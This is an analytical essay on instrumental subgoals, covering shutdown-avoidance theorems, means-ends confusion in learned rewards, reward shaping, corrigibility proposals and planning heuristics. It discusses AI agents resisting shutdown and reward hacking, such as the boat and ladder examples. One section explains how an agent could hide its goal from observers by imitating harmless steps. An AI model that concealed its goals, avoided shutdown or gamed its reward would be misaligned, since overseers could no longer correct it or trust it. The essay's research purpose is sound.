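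Similarly, if one road leads to two villages and another leads to a ditch with ten marked positions, far more reassignments make the ditch the better destination. One could object that a sensible robot would see little difference between the muddy positions. Thorstad accepts this but points out that the objection gives up on counting states, since a robot might equally see little difference between Dreamland and an ordinary shutdown. The count is informative only if the states differ in ways that could plausibly matter to the agent's goals.

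Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent pursues its own goals, not reassignments of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of outcomes increases the number of bad reassignments without making him more likely to commit a crime. By the same reasoning, if designers train a robot to shut down on request, we can't infer how likely the training is to fail from the number of reward functions that favour staying on.

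Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments are more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards, but add that avoiding the bad ones may be hard. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed this in 2023 by considering only goals compatible with an agent's training. They argue that an agent with such a goal is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is still a mathematical analysis, not an experiment, and Clark (2026) notes in *The Veto Variable* that it assumes the agent has learned some goal consistent with its training.

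Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an agent's desires are random. He assumes that every possible outcome has the same expected desirability, that each outcome's actual desirability is as likely to be above that expected value as below it by any given amount, and that learning how much the agent wants one outcome tells us nothing about how much it wants the others. Under these assumptions, an agent making a single choice between two acts is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are.

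With three or more acts, a bias towards certainty appears. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of the other two has two possible outcomes of its own, both equally likely. If we draw the desirability of all five outcomes independently from the same normal distribution, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging two outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the mean, so an uncertain act is less often the best or the worst.

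Gallow calls this a bias towards leaving less up to chance. He also finds biases towards preserving one's desires and towards having more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The bias towards having more choices later agrees with Turner and colleagues' theorems, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or resources. If an agent is new and disruptive, for example, its survival may leave more up to chance than its destruction. He concludes that we shouldn't give better than even odds to the agent protecting its life or acquiring resources.

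Tarsney's reply starts from a comparison that doesn't depend on how common each goal is. Suppose one position offers every option that another does, and more. An agent can ignore the extra options, so the first position is no worse for any goal and better for some. A subgoal's marginal value can't be negative for the same reason. If a surviving agent can always do nothing, and doing nothing has the same results as being destroyed, then survival is never worse than destruction.

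If the larger position lets the agent shift some probability from any outcome to any other, relative to the smaller one, then every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger position. Such an agent would also accept some small loss or risk to reach it. But real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney recognises that his comparison seldom applies to them exactly. Gallow adds that a larger menu can be a burden, since choosing from it takes time and other people may resent it.

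Clark answers Gallow by deriving the direction of one incentive without assuming a distribution over goals. Suppose an agent treats its goal as settled, needs to keep running to achieve it, and sees no benefit in human corrections. The chance that people will override the agent lowers what it can expect to achieve, so other things being equal, it has a reason to want that chance reduced. Clark accepts that this argument doesn't predict what the agent will do, because it doesn't establish whether the incentive outweighs the drawbacks of acting on it.

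### Inferring the parent from the subgoal

If a subgoal is useful for many goals, an observer learns little from seeing an agent pursue it. We can make this precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot is working either on the delivery or on the photographs, and an observer sees it charge:

P(delivery | charge) / P(photographs | charge) = [P(delivery) / P(photographs)] × [P(charge | delivery) / P(charge | photographs)]

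The last ratio measures how strongly the observation favours one parent over the other. If the two errands are equally likely beforehand and the robot charges 95% of the time for either, the ratio is 1 and the probability of a delivery stays at 50%. If the robot then loads a parcel, which it does 90% of the time for a delivery and 5% of the time for photographs, the odds become 18 to 1 and the probability of a delivery rises to about 95%.

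The way an agent pursues a shared subgoal can still reveal the parent goal. A robot that charges to exactly the level needed for the site is probably going there. Charging during a power shortage is evidence against a goal of saving electricity. These clues get weaker when a subgoal's results are interchangeable. Money can pay for almost anything and a full battery can power any errand, so an observer can't tell from either one what it will be used for.

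An agent could hide its ultimate goal this way, perhaps without trying to. Suppose a goal takes ten steps, and the first nine are the same for every other goal the observer considers likely. The observer learns nothing about the goal until the tenth step. An agent that wants to hide its goal can also choose methods that a harmless agent would use, which brings the ratios closer to 1. Subgoals that serve many goals also appear in the plans of many agents, so much of what an observer sees will reveal little about an agent's ultimate goal.

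How well this works depends on how exact the match is. If nine independent observations each favour one goal by a ratio of only 1.2, together they multiply the odds in its favour by about 5.2, so an agent would have to imitate the other goal's small details as well as its main steps. The case for easy hiding also depends on common steps making up a large share of the work towards most goals, and we don't know what that share is.

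The same uncertainty affects the search for detached value. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the robot has come to value a full battery for its own sake. Seeing it charge before an errand doesn't change this probability if a normal robot would charge just as often. Suppose the owner then cancels every errand and tells the robot that no more will come. If a robot with detached value would still charge 95% of the time and a normal one 5% of the time, seeing the robot charge raises the probability to about 68%.

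### What "predictably" can mean

Suppose charging takes a robot 3 minutes, saves it 5 minutes on each of 80 possible errands, and saves nothing on another 20. A robot that knows its errand should charge only if the errand is one of the 80. If the robot must decide before it learns its errand, and all 100 are equally likely, it expects to save 4 minutes by charging, so it should always charge. But if the company takes nine out of ten jobs from the group of 20, the expected saving falls to 0.5 minutes and the robot shouldn't charge in advance, even though charging still helps with 80% of the possible errands.

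To predict whether an agent will pursue a subgoal, we need to know which goals the agent is likely to have, how much the subgoal helps with each, and what the agent must give up to pursue it. Knowing that the subgoal would help with most possible goals isn't enough. A subgoal that raises every goal's chance of success from 98% to 99% helps with more goals than one that raises half of them from 10% to 90%, but an agent may have much less reason to pursue it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

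Less information is enough in extreme cases. Tarsney points out that an agent able to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be in nearly the best possible position for any goal. If an agent has a good chance of reaching that position, we can expect trying to be worthwhile for most goals, unless the attempt requires large sacrifices or the agent already expects an excellent result without it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing agents, where nobody can get near such a position and trying is very risky.

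## Theorems and arguments: subgoals whose value no longer depends on their parents

A subgoal that serves many goals can be very valuable, but it should lose that value when the agent no longer has those goals. Yudkowsky (2001) made this a design rule in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In his scheme, if an agent wants A and predicts that B will lead to A, B inherits some of A's desirability, but only while the agent still wants A and still expects B to lead to it.

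In one of his examples, A has a desirability of 23.75 and its absence 8.94, a difference of 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A therefore has a value of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If a goal that A serves then loses value and A's desirability drops to 19, the difference shrinks to 10.06 and E's value falls to 8.35 without anyone having to edit it directly.

Subgoals in this scheme are stored intermediate results. An agent with enough computing power could skip them and score every action by its predicted effect on the top-level goals. Yudkowsky wants the agent to treat that calculation as the standard and its subgoals as an approximation. The approximation can go wrong because an action that achieves a useful subgoal doesn't always help achieve the goal above it. Charging at a remote dock fills the battery, and a full battery usually makes a delivery possible, but if the dock is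 too far from the customer, charging there never leads to a delivery. An agent that passed value along one link at a time would still assign value to charging there.

Yudkowsky uses the term "subgoal stomp" for a subgoal whose pursuit damages the goals above it. For example, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone who wanted the proof. This can happen because the agent failed to look far enough ahead, or because its designer gave it, as a top-level goal, something that was only a subgoal in the designer's mind. In the second case, the agent never received the reasons for the goal or the limits those reasons imply. People also use the term more narrowly, for a subgoal that has detached value because it has replaced the goal it used to serve.

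His main safeguard is to recheck the whole chain from subgoal to top-level goal before any major action. The agent can invent a plan using local rules that take little computation, then run the more demanding check once, on the finished plan. It should also record where each shortcut came from, so that it can discard the shortcut when the supporting subgoal lapses. He illustrates the danger with a programmer who asks an AI for the time every evening for eight weeks, always between 6:22 and 6:53. One day the programmer asks at 7:13, and the AI, which has learned to start with "six", answers "Six-thirteen".

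Out-of-date subgoals matter most when nothing else is left to pursue. Yudkowsky considers an agent that has permanently achieved its only goal. Every action should now have a desirability of zero, but if the agent has failed to update even one subgoal, it may pursue that subgoal because even a small leftover value is greater than zero.

These safeguards need explicit links from each subgoal to its parents, which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not have. Yudkowsky dismissed the idea that repeated positive feedback could strengthen a subgoal until it took over the goal system, which he considered a projection of human psychology. That was reasonable for the architecture he proposed, but it doesn't settle whether this could happen in agents that learn from feedback.

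### How value detaches

The mildest case is a stored estimate that the agent hasn't yet updated. Suppose a robot has learned that charging brings later rewards worth 16, and its owner then cancels all errands. Each fruitless charge lowers the estimate by a quarter, from 16 to 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1, 3.8 and then 2.8. If each charge carries a penalty of 3, the robot charges six times for nothing and then stops. An overestimate like this tends to correct itself because it leads the agent to try the action, but the error remains if the agent stops learning when the designer deploys it.

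A bonus written into the reward is different because experience can't correct it. If the designer adds 4 to the reward for every charge and charging subtracts 3, the robot gains 1 each time, whether or not it has errands. The robot is maximising a reward that includes the bonus, so a perfect learner will pursue it more reliably than a poor one. In a boat-racing game, designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle through the same targets without finishing the lap.

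An agent that learns its reward function from people's choices can also come to value a subgoal independently of the goal it serves. Somebody who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly concludes the person likes vegetables will keep serving them when it could have looked for healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give this example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* and prove that a very small confusion between means and ends can lead to the worst possible behaviour.

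### Mixing reward with value

A policy's quality here is its average reward per step over the long run. Let r be the true reward for each state and r\* the best achievable average. The relative value of a state, V\*(s), is the expected sum of r − r\* over future steps when the agent starts in s and acts optimally. A state with a low reward can have a high relative value if high rewards soon follow, as is typical of instrumental goals.

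The agent maximises a proxy reward r̂, which may differ from r. Marklund and colleagues say that the proxy conflates reward and value if, for some c > 0, some constant k and some β greater than 0 and at most 1,

c · r̂ + k = (1 − β) · r + β · V\*

The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1 the proxy rewards the agent for value alone. The definition includes the constants c and k because multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. It also assumes that V\* isn't just a rescaled copy of r, since confusing the two would then do no harm.

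Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | True reward | "Move" leads to | "Stay" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise the common state | Common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Terminal goal | Instrumental goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

For example, the common state could be a robot waiting for work, the instrumental goal a charging dock where each step gives a reward of −1, and the terminal goal a delivery. After a delivery, the robot returns to waiting whatever action it takes.

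With M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a robot that always moves waits 100 steps on average, charges for one and delivers for one. It earns 99 every 102 steps, an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. A robot that goes to the dock and stays there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of b at the dock and leaves the other rewards unchanged. The full round averages (100 + b)/102 per step and staying at the dock averages b, so staying has the higher average when b is more than 100/101, or about 0.99. Raising the dock's reward from −1 to 1 is therefore enough to keep the robot there permanently, at a true average reward of −1 per step. The delivery reward is still a hundred times the dock reward, but the robot can collect it only once every 102 steps.

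With the relative value of waiting set to 0, the dock has a value of 97.06 and the delivery 99.03. The dock's value is high because a robot there has already got through the long wait. If the degree of conflation is β, the proxy reward at the dock is −1 + 98.06β, and the robot stays there once β exceeds about 2%. For large M and small ε, this threshold is close to ε + 1/M.

Since both terms can be as small as we like, no fixed degree of conflation is safe in every version of the example. Marklund and colleagues prove this in their first theorem. If a proxy conflates reward and value to at least some fixed degree, then for large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. Their proof uses the conditions ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter than necessary. At β = 0.05, these conditions require M above 3,600, but with ε = 1/100 the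 robot already gets stuck at M = 100.

They also explain the result geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent spending all the time in one of the three states. No policy can spend more than one step in 102 on deliveries, so the achievable points form a very flat region along the bottom edge. A small change in the relative rewards can move the best point from one corner of that region to another.

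### Learning the wrong reward from choices

The next two theorems concern a standard way of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and a program looks for rewards that would explain their choices. The program assumes that people compare only the total reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also add the value of the state where the clip ends.

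Consider two one-step clips with the same starting state. The reward for the start cancels out, so people choose according to the values of the two end states. The program attributes the choice to the rewards of those states, and with unlimited data it learns

r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V\*(s) − V\*(s′)

If chains of such comparisons link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1. In the three-state example, "stay" and "move" provide the comparisons needed. From the common state, the comparison is between waiting and the dock, and from the dock, it is between the dock and a delivery.

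Once the program has learned this reward, staying at the dock is the best policy whenever M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/100 the bound is about 1.01, so even if a delivery is worth only 2, the robot stays at the dock and never delivers anything. This happens even though the people who taught it valued the dock correctly, as a step towards a delivery. Longer clips include more actual reward, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value from them. Marklund and colleagues expect this to cause the same problem.

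They identify two properties that make an environment prone to this failure. It has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and it has high-value states, with reward well below average, that the agent can visit often. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. It can easily reach the top rung repeatedly, while completing the level ends the game. An agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

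A hypothetical AI therapist has the same incentive. Treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder may start by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute and then build up to longer periods. A therapist that is rewarded for each short success, and gets no more rewards once the patient is cured, gets the most reward by never moving the patient past one minute. Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down and it has learned to value the steps towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep taking those steps.

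The paper proves its first theorem only for the three-state example and leaves a general version to future work. It also describes its definition as probably too strict for real systems, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V\*. The arcade game provides evidence for the mechanism, but the therapist and shutdown cases are only illustrations.

### Bonuses that cancel out

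Rewarding a subgoal doesn't have to cause any of this. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add a bonus without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state a number, its potential Φ(s), and pays the agent for changes in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the old state, s′ is the new one and γ is the discount rate. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses are

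[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

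Suppose a full battery has a potential of 5, an empty one has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The robot gets 4.5 for charging and loses 5 when the battery runs flat. If the battery runs flat on the next step, the discounted loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the reward for charging. If the robot stays charged, it loses 0.5 on every later step, and those discounted losses also add up to 4.5. The robot therefore can't gain by charging repeatedly or by sitting in its dock.

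The relative values that trapped the robot in the three-state example (0, 97.06 and 99.03) can guide it if the designer rewards changes in value. We use them as potentials and set γ to 1, since the example has no discounting. The expected reward for moving is then 0.97 in every state: 0.01 × 97.06 while waiting, −1 + 99.03 − 97.06 at the dock, and 100 − 99.03 after a delivery. The reward for staying at the dock is −1. The robot no longer has to wait for a delivery to find out that it is making progress, and it has no reason to stop halfway.

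Subtracting the average of 0.97 gives the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Marklund and colleagues note that an agent rewarded with the exact advantage keeps the same optimal policies. But W. Bradley Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The cancellation works for any function of the state, but errors in a learned reward don't have to be differences between potentials.

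For a shared subgoal, even a badly wrong potential therefore does not change the best policy. A designer could use the path sum of 10,240 from the chain of ten diamonds, or forget to change the potential when the owner cancels every errand. An agent that had finished learning and weighed later losses correctly would still charge only when charging was worthwhile. An agent that considered only its next reward could charge because it would gain 4.5 and give up only 3, ignoring the later loss.

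When a task ends after a finite number of steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't disappear, so if the day ends with the battery full, the robot keeps part of the bonus. Setting the potential to zero whenever the task ends removes that remainder.

### Do more parents make detachment likelier?

None of these results requires the subgoal to have more than one parent. To apply them to shared subgoals, we have to work out how extra parents change the numbers.

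Under the assumptions of the theorem on learning from choices, the learned reward for a state includes all the value that the state gets from later goals. If a charge serves three errands worth 5 each and the robot has no other source of power, the robot will learn from people's choices that being charged is worth 15 more than being flat, compared with 5 more for a single errand. If the owner later cancels the three errands and nobody retrains the robot, the learned difference stays at 15. Substitutes limit this leftover value, because people would value the charge at no more than 4 if a spare pack were available at a cost of 4.

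Extra parents may also lower the degree of conflation needed to trap the agent, depending on how they share the subgoal. The table applies the three-state example to jobs worth 10 each.

| Arrangement | ε | M | Conflation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job per charge | 0.01 | 10 | 11.2% |
| Ten jobs per charge | 0.01 | 100 | 2.0% |
| A hundred jobs per charge | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| One job per charge, ten times as often | 0.1 | 10 | 22.3% |

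When one charge serves many jobs, less conflation is enough to keep the robot at the dock, though the threshold never falls below about ε. When each extra job needs its own charge and keeps the robot busier, more conflation is needed, because the robot gives up more real work by staying at the dock. In this model, a shared execution is therefore riskier than a reused skill. No theorem extends this pattern to larger environments.

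The rest of the argument is conjecture. Designers may be more inclined to add a bonus for a subgoal that helps with everything. Training may also strengthen whatever an agent does in many different tasks until it does it regardless of the task. Experiments on habits in animals and on goal drift in language models are relevant to this second idea, but the theorems do not cover it.

Detached value may also last longer in a subgoal with many parents. In the earlier example, it didn't change the robot's behavior until the owner cancelled the last errand, so training may have had nothing to correct before then. But this doesn't explain how an agent would acquire detached value. Parents that come and go could even make that less likely, because the usefulness of charging rises and falls with them during training.

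Yudkowsky argues that being useful for many goals does not make a subgoal able to override them. A subgoal's usefulness for most possible goals is a fact about the range of possible agents, and it "doesn't lend the subgoal magical powers in any specific goal system". This is right about an agent that recomputes its subgoals. For other agents, the number of parent goals matters only through the ways a subgoal's value can stop depending on them, and the evidence is stronger for some of these ways than for others.

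### Are subgoals restrained by their neighbours?

Some writers think true subgoals are safer than top-level goals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, start with somebody whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But while fetching cocoa powder, the baker has to keep the oven and the eggs intact, because the cake needs them too. The subgoal of fetching cocoa therefore comes with limits that the top-level goal does not.

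The limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so she avoids wasting ingredients that any dish might need. She also puts the eggs where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish, and a chef whose top-level goal is one cake might seize them all. A chef baking the cake to help the restaurant has a reason to leave them available to her colleagues, because their work serves the same goal.

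Marginal value supports the first part of this argument. If fetching the cocoa breaks the eggs, even the best plan that includes the trip produces no cake, so the trip is worth nothing, however badly the recipe needs cocoa. But the reason to spare the eggs comes from the parent goal. A robot with detached value for cocoa lacks that reason, just as the robot at the dock had no reason to leave for its delivery.

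Wentworth and Lorell go further and suggest building an agent with no top-level goals, only limits that protect the subgoals most agents share. They hope such an agent would be corrigible, meaning it would let people correct it or shut it down. A commenter on their essay predicted that it would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, since those are useful for almost anything. The reply was that it would do so only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would leave the results available for others to use.

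Another commenter describes the proposal as a directed graph in which every goal points to a further goal. A finite graph like this must contain a cycle, so it can't be a goal DAG. A cycle also makes the values hard to determine. Suppose A matters only because it leads to B with probability p, and B only because it leads to A with probability q. Then A's value must equal pq times itself. If pq is less than 1, both values are zero, and if pq is 1, any value for A satisfies the equation. The agent therefore needs another source of value, which Wentworth and Lorell have not yet formally described.

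One idea from the discussion is to replace fixed limits with internal prices. An agent that can't plan everything at once could put a price on each hour of robot time or tonne of ore and charge every subgoal for what it uses. This resembles the penalty for dock time in the repair-kit problem, and it works well when subgoals compete for a resource. It works less well when they share one execution, because splitting the cost of a battery recharge equally can make the agent drop a small errand that is worth including.

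Critics also doubt that the restraint would protect outsiders. Chefs cooperate because they work for the same restaurant, and their care for the kitchen does little for the cockroaches. One commenter recalls a friend playing loud music in the woods at night, when the rest of the group saw nobody to disturb but the commenter thought of the animals asleep in the trees. Another critic argues that the restraint fails once one agent is powerful enough to ignore everyone else's goals.

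*Simplifying Corrigibility* instead argues that an AI that wants roughly what we want would try to acquire most of the traits people hope for in a corrigible agent, but that a willingness to accept changes to itself would not arise by default. Top-level control requires this trait in subgoals, because a subgoal has to change when its parent does.

### Doubts about the distinction

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the distinction between terminal and instrumental goals is confused. He compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are simply older than many others, and so much depends on them that they have become hard to replace. One could call them "terminal" because evolution seldom changes them and later genes seem to exist to pass them on, but their age and the number of things that depend on them explain both facts. Ngo suggests that people similarly start with a few early values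 and develop strategies for achieving them, and that some of these strategies become entrenched and lead to further strategies. We could describe this process by asking which goals have power over which others and how easily each can be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

On Ngo's account, detached value is a normal part of how goals develop, and a strategy that outlives its purpose may be one of the better things about a person. But a common change isn't necessarily a desirable one. A company whose middle managers have taken over its direction has also developed new goals, and its founders might have badly wanted to prevent that. The old distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is also still useful. Somebody who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn it isn't healthy, while somebody who likes the taste has no reason to. Ngo's account can describe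 one preference as easier to change than the other, but it can't explain why without referring to the person's beliefs.

Yudkowsky argues that an agent will try to prevent a habit if it foresees that the habit will make it insensitive to its purposes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* weakens the general form of this argument. If instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, the agent could let a subgoal take over without being irrational. A designer who wants to keep a subgoal's value dependent on its parent goals would then have to build in that protection.

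*Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reply to Ngo, keeps part of the distinction but describes it as a matter of control. Suppose a process in somebody's mind has the goal of getting caffeine, chooses coffee and starts a second process to get some. The coffee machine is broken, so the first process switches to tea. The second process should then stop, rather than send the person to a coffee shop. The essay proposes that minds have developed ways to enforce this, such as limiting what a subordinate process can consider and being able to shut it down. The alternative is to choose processes whose own values lead them to cooperate, which avoids the loss of ability that the essay associates with close management.

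This account allows for a case that Yudkowsky's rule excludes, in which a process wants coffee for its own sake but still stops on command. The top-level goal would then control what the agent does without being the source of all its values, but only while the manager can enforce that control. The evidence for the account is mostly the essay's observations of how minds seem to work, and one commenter doubts that wanting coffee involves creating anything like a separate agent. The same commenter points out that processes could manage one another with nothing in charge of them all. Withdrawing a top-level goal would then remove one manager among several, and a subgoal could continue under the others.

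## Experiments with planners: estimating and merging common subgoals

A planner that recalculates its estimates in every situation can't carry over value from cancelled goals, but it can still misjudge a subgoal that serves several current goals. Researchers have run planners on hundreds of standard problems to see how much such mistakes matter.

A typical planner simulates actions and soon has more possible states than it can explore, so it uses a heuristic, a formula that estimates the remaining cost of a plan from a given state. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. A\* search adds the cost of reaching each state to its estimate and continues from the state with the lowest total. A\* finds a lowest-cost plan if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that it never overestimates the remaining cost.

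### Three estimates of the same cost

Calculating the remaining cost exactly is as hard as planning. Many heuristics use the delete relaxation, a simplified problem in which actions make facts true but never make any false. After driving to the customer, the robot still counts as being at its dock, and a charged battery stays charged. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) reports that 12 of the 13 planners that competed in 2004 without guaranteeing optimal plans used heuristics based on plans for this relaxed problem.

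Suppose the robot's battery is flat and charging costs 3. Once charged, the robot can make the delivery for 2 and take the photographs for 4.

The additive heuristic gives a cost of 0 to any fact p that is already true. For any other fact,

h(p) = min over actions a that achieve p of [ cost(a) + Σ h(q) over the preconditions q of a ]

The estimate for the whole problem is the sum of h over all the goals. The delivery costs 3 + 2 = 5 and the photographs cost 3 + 4 = 7, so the total is 12, which counts the 3 for the charge twice. This is the path sum with costs passing up the graph instead of values passing down.

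The max heuristic replaces both sums with maxima. It gives max(5, 7) = 7, which is admissible but leaves out everything required for the goal with the lower estimate.

To compute the relaxed-plan heuristic, introduced with the planner FF, the program records the action it chose for each fact. It then works backwards from the goals, collects the chosen actions in one set, and adds up their costs. Charging appears in the set once, so the estimate is 3 + 2 + 4 = 9.

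| Heuristic | Estimate before charging | Estimate after charging | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Max | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Relaxed plan | 9 | 6 | 3 |

The fall in the heuristic estimate measures how much progress charging makes toward the goals. Under the additive heuristic, this fall grows by 3 for each errand that needs the charge, even though the robot charges only once.

If one charge lasts all day, the true cost is 9 and the relaxed-plan estimate is correct. If each errand drains the battery, the robot has to charge twice and the true cost is 12. The relaxed-plan estimate is still 9 because the relaxation ignores battery drain, while the additive estimate happens to be correct.

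### Steiner trees

Exact costs are hard to find even within the relaxation. *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) explains that Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a relaxed plan exists takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard. The heuristics above avoid this difficulty by choosing the lowest-cost way to achieve each fact separately.

*Trees of Shortest Paths vs. Steiner Trees* (Keyder and Geffner, 2009) shows what this shortcut misses. A Steiner tree is the shortest network that connects a set of points, possibly through extra points. In the paper's example, we can think of the points to connect as the robot's dock, the customer and the building site, with a road junction as an extra point. A direct road from the dock to either destination has length 5. The road from the dock to the junction has length 4, and the road from the junction to each destination has length 2.

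In the delete relaxation, the robot still counts as being at the junction after it leaves, so a plan needs to include the road to the junction only once. The optimal relaxed plan therefore has a cost of 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. But reaching either destination alone through the junction has a cost of 6, so the heuristics use the two direct roads, and the additive and relaxed-plan estimates are both 10. Counting each action once doesn't lower the estimate here, because the two routes share no road.

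The junction has a marginal value of 10 − 8 = 2 for the two errands together but no value for either errand alone. An agent that keeps a separate goal tree for each errand undervalues a shared charge in the same way. The relaxed-plan heuristic therefore corrects double counting but not this undervaluation.

Another of Keyder and Geffner's examples shows how the error can leave a search without guidance. An agent has to perform two tasks, one of which it can do in either of two places. To put numbers on their layout, suppose the agent has to take photographs four steps to the east and leave a parcel at a locker, either two steps to the west or five steps to the east. The best plan is to do both tasks in the east, for a cost of 5. The heuristics instead add the distance to the western locker to the distance to the photography site, for an estimate of 2 + 4 = 6. The estimate is still 6 after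 one step west (1 + 5) or one step east (3 + 3), so neither move lowers it.

### Repairing a relaxed plan

Keyder and Geffner's remedy starts from an ordinary relaxed plan and improves it. The program picks a fact that the plan achieves and finds the actions that serve only that fact. It sets these aside, along with any actions that depend on the fact, and treats everything the remaining actions achieve as already available. It then looks for a lower-cost way to achieve the fact from there. If it finds one, it swaps in the new actions and repeats the process until no swap lowers the plan's cost.

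For the two lockers, the program picks "parcel left in a locker". The rest of the plan already takes the robot four steps east, and the eastern locker is one step further, so the program replaces two steps west with one step east. The estimate falls from 6 steps to 5, which is correct.

The procedure doesn't always find the best solution. In the road network, it can replace the direct road to the customer, which costs 5, with a route from the site through the junction, which costs 2 + 2 = 4, lowering the total from 10 to 9. It then can't reach the site through the junction, because the new plan reaches the junction from the site, and the procedure rules out anything that depends on the fact it is trying to replace. It therefore stops at 9, one more than the best solution.

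They also apply the procedure to goals that the agent may give up. In one example, one package is worth 5 and another is worth 3, and giving up a package costs as much as it is worth. Fetching the first takes two moves costing 2 each. The original relaxed plan fetches it and gives up the second, for a cost of 4 + 3 = 7, because a separate trip for the second package isn't worthwhile. The repaired plan fetches both for 6, because the trip for the first package takes the agent most of the way to the second, leaving only one more move, which costs 2. Without the repair, the agent would have undervalued the shared trip and given up a goal worth achieving.

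Keyder and Geffner tested the procedure on ten sets of 30 problems and allowed 30 minutes for each problem. Nine of the sets came from a planning competition. Both versions of the planner used greedy search.

| Problem set | Solved with original plans | Solved with repaired plans |
|---|---|---|
| Printer control | 16 | 24 |
| Elevators | 11 | 19 |
| Optional goals | 26 | 28 |
| Scanalyzer | 22 | 18 |
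| Sokoban | 27 | 23 |
| Other five sets | 112 | 111 |
| Total | 214 | 223 |

In the first three sets, the planner examined far fewer states, often by a factor of ten or more. The average cost of its final plans was also 28% lower for elevators and 35% lower for optional goals. In the other sets, the repairs took time and brought little benefit. Outside printer control and elevators, the number of solved problems fell from 187 to 180.

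A better relaxed plan also doesn't guarantee a better final plan. In peg solitaire, the repairs reduced the cost of relaxed plans by 36% on average, the largest improvement in any set, but the cost of the final plans fell by only about 1%.

### When counting twice does no harm

Recent comparisons give little reason to think overcounting by itself makes a planner worse. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) tested 19 existing heuristics with greedy search on 720 problems. The additive heuristic solved the most, 352, and FF's relaxed-plan heuristic solved 350. The max heuristic solved 153, not many more than the 116 solved with almost no guidance. A heuristic based on an optimal relaxed plan, which accounts for sharing correctly within the relaxation, solved only 214, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. Gestrin and Seipp point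 out that greedy search puts admissible heuristics at a disadvantage, since these were designed for finding optimal plans.

They also had language models rewrite heuristic programs over hundreds of rounds and kept the programs that did best on a separate set of training problems. The best program solved 368 of the 720 problems. It starts from the relaxed-plan cost and adds a penalty for each unachieved goal, equal to the goal's own additive cost but capped at the cost of the whole relaxed plan. It adds a further penalty when several actions in the plan change the same variable. The program divides the penalties by the cost of the cheapest action before adding them.

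For our robot, the relaxed plan costs 9, the goals have additive costs of 5 and 7, and the cheapest action costs 2. If one charge lasts all day, the score is 9 + (5 + 7)/2 = 15. If each errand drains the battery, three actions change the battery's state, which adds two penalties of 2 and gives 9 + (5 + 7 + 4)/2 = 17. The program counts the charge more than once in both cases, and 15 is far above the true cost of 9. But unlike the ordinary relaxed-plan heuristic, it gives a higher score when the robot has to charge twice.

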